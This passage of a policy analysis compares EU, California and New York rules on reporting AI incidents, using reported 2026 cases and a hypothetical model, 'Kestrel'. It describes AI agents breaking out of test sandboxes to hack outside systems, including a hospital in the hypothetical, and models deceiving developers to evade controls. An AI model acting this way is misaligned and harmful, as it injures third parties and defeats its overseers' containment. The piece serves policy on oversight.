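The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The time runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so good monitoring matters as much as a short deadline. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the intrusion by Opus 4.6, and a five-day limit would not have started until then.

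### What the Commission can do

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

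A company can be fined for obstructing investigators even if its model turns out to be safe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, says that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation are each enough for a fine.

Regulators' access to models used to depend on developers' goodwill. In the spring, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It agreed to share the model in June, after months of requests.

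The AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI, but fewer specialists. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while AISI had about 100 employees in May. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel could be especially useful for incidents during testing. Some OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet, which no outsider could have known about, weeks before the Hugging Face breach came to light.

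A large fine could have political consequences. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Any threshold based on computing power can miss a capable model trained efficiently.

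Besides publishing a framework, these companies must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

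The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers other harm if it results from a catastrophe, roughly a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception.

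New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The biggest difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which in New York is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company with billions in revenue would probably lose more money from the bad publicity than from the fine.

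### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose that on 10 March 2027, three weeks before any customer gets Kestrel, the model is attempting a hacking test on a network its developer believes is sealed. It finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a hospital in Belgium and copies 4,000 patient records. The hospital's patient portal is down for a day, but nobody is hurt. On Friday 12 March, the developer works out what happened.

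| Rules | Who has to be told | Deadline | Do they apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, by the developer | 17 March | Disputed, because Kestrel is not yet on the market |
| RAISE Act | New York state, by the developer | 15 March | Probably not |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, by the developer | 27 March | Probably not |
| EU data protection law | The national data protection authority, by the hospital | 72 hours after the hospital learns of the breach | Yes |

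The two state laws probably do not apply because there are no injuries and the damage is far below $1 billion. Using an open connection does not deceive anyone, so a lawyer could argue that Kestrel deceived its developer only if the model had hidden what it was doing and the escape showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

None of the three sets of AI rules clearly requires the developer to tell the hospital. The hospital's own strict deadline starts only when it discovers the breach. If the developer reports only to the EU in Brussels, the Belgian hospital might go on using stolen passwords for weeks. If Kestrel had broken into a hospital in Ohio, the developer might not have to report the incident to any AI regulator.

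Suppose the attack also shuts down the emergency department, and a patient dies. California's and New York's definitions would then cover the incident, because a loss of control caused a death. The EU code would allow ten days to report the death, or two days to report the shutdown if it counted as serious and irreversible. The dispute over testing would remain.

A developer could avoid most of this uncertainty by meeting the shortest deadline that might apply. It would telephone the hospital on 12 March, send every regulator that might have jurisdiction a short first report by 15 March, and correct the details later. Early reports contain mistakes, as Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents did, but a hospital can act on an incomplete warning.

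### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The July breaches gave the Commission its first hard case. Its officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the Commission could enforce the rules, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

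The European Commission called a special meeting of the Act's expert panel for 9 October to discuss loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests had gone to the providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

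On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU.

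Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale.

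Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach and released it to the public on 9 July, in the same month. The exemption is hard to apply to any test of that model after its release. It is much easier to apply to the other OpenAI model in those tests, which the company never meant to release. Under the Act, the exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that term refers to planned trials outside a simulated environment, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline.

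Timing may be a second problem. The July breaches happened after the duties began but before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting them. The September run, in which an OpenAI model contacted an outside chatbot, happened after the Commission gained that power but did far less harm.

The Commission's reading of the exemption will affect developers more than any decision it makes about fines. If the exemption covers tests of hacking ability, a company could comply fully with the Act and still have no duty under it to contain the model before it goes on sale.

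### The September accord

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 55. What it has instead is the two-page accord of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
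2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all the others and makes sure the company acts on them.

The second layer addresses a weakness OpenAI had discovered nine days earlier, when its monitoring raised an alert but the automatic shutdown failed. An internal team that regularly tested the shutdown could have found the fault sooner.

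The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The deadlines set in December at least let outsiders see whether the companies have done what they promised. California might be able to do more, because a company that writes the accord's controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53 has to follow them.

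### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. They can publish what they find, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

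OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admitted METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

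Preparing for an inspection can itself reveal incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident because its staff were gathering records for METR. An assessor who works inside the company can also ask about records that nobody thought to gather, which an auditor who visits once a year with a checklist is unlikely to do.

Redaction is sometimes reasonable. If METR found a path from a test network to the internet, publishing the details before the company had closed it would help attackers. But a company could use the same right to remove an embarrassing fact, and readers couldn't tell from a blacked-out line which kind of information was removed. Assessors could reduce this risk by stating how much the company removed and the general reason, and by agreeing on a maximum delay before publishing the details, as security researchers do when they report a flaw to a software maintainer.

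Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but METR lacks those examiners' authority. It is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and they work for an agency that can punish it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would come closer to the banking model. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards. The hazard levels would have to be ready within six months, which is ambitious given that AISI's hardest tests can go out of date in less time.

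### What developers ask of legislators

OpenAI now asks Congress for binding rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes a federal law that would require safety frameworks, annual outside audits, protection for model weights and whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents. The law would also make CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

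That deadline would keep developers from waiting indefinitely, as they may now, for officials to decide whether their models are covered. But unless Congress also gave CAISI many more staff, as OpenAI recommends, companies might legally release models that nobody had finished testing.

Under the June blueprint, developers would report incidents only for "deployed models". That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed seven weeks later. The company has since changed its position. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models get past during development or testing, if the models also access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. This rule would close the largest gap in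 the Kestrel example by requiring the developer to notify the hospital directly.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had passed. Two of them concern inspection. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and says it changed its position because of the recent jump in its models' abilities.

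In October OpenAI published a second blueprint, this time about cyber defence. OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage, and that governments should use it by modernising old systems and paying for neglected maintenance as well as spreading AI tools. It also wants its proposed security duties to cover businesses that build products on AI models. This makes sense after a year in which thieves repeatedly used other people's API keys, though it would spread the cost of securing AI over many more companies. OpenAI promises separate proposals on slowing AI development when safety falls behind.

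In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, from opposite parties, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's June blueprint (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the draft was 269 pages long and that people were already arguing about its preemption clauses, which would override state laws (*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, 2026). In August, after Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked an outside system, lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

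A narrower law might be easier to pass. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the summer's failures came from badly built test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. Congress could respond by setting up an incident reporting system, without first settling how dangerous the models are. The experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that the models' own behaviour also played a part, but a reporting law would be useful either way.

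OpenAI's interests and the public's may differ most on preemption. OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to replace state rules on the same risks, so that companies don't have to follow several versions. The danger is that the federal law could leave out protections that state laws provide. SB 53's definition of an incident applies whether or not the company has released the model. If Congress had adopted the June blueprint's wording and overridden the states, California would have lost its right to be told about the worst accidents in testing. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum and letting states go further, but companies would not get the uniformity they want.

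### The case that companies shape their own rules

Critics see a conflict of interest, because the companies draft the severity scales, choose their assessors, sit with officials while they write the tests, and propose the laws. Khan points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders in the week the June blueprint appeared. longform.social quotes an analyst, Gogia, who argues that large developers help to define thresholds and audit templates that everyone else inherits, so such rules can become "a moat dressed as maturity". OpenAI's plan, for example, would bar federal agencies from buying products for sensitive work if those products relied on an unevaluated model. A small company building on such a model would lose those customers, even if it had no say in whether the model was evaluated.

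OpenAI replies that large developers already make most of these decisions privately, and that public rules would take some of that power away. Lehane wants the heaviest duties to fall only on the few companies with the most capable models, and to spare start-ups. Such a rule would burden OpenAI more than it would a new competitor, at least until the competitor has equally capable models.

It helps to judge each proposal separately by how much it would constrain the company proposing it. A duty to notify the victims of test accidents would have constrained OpenAI in 2026, because it took three months to tell the Australian government about an intrusion. A testing centre that cannot block a release constrains it much less. Legislators can accept the notification duty and still strengthen the proposal for a testing centre.

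The other complaint is that companies call for caution while racing to develop AI themselves. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while trying to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if safety required it. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

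Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so developers who care about safety should be at the front. It gave a similar reason for the change in February, saying that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next model by six weeks. This shows that it will still accept some delay, but the company made the decision alone and can end the delay without anyone else's approval.

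Every competitor can use the same argument about the others, and if all of them do, none of them stops. A law that applied to all American developers would remove much of this excuse, though not the part about China. If Anthropic and OpenAI believe what they say about competition, they have a strong reason to support rules that could delay or block their own releases, and legislators can fairly expect that support.
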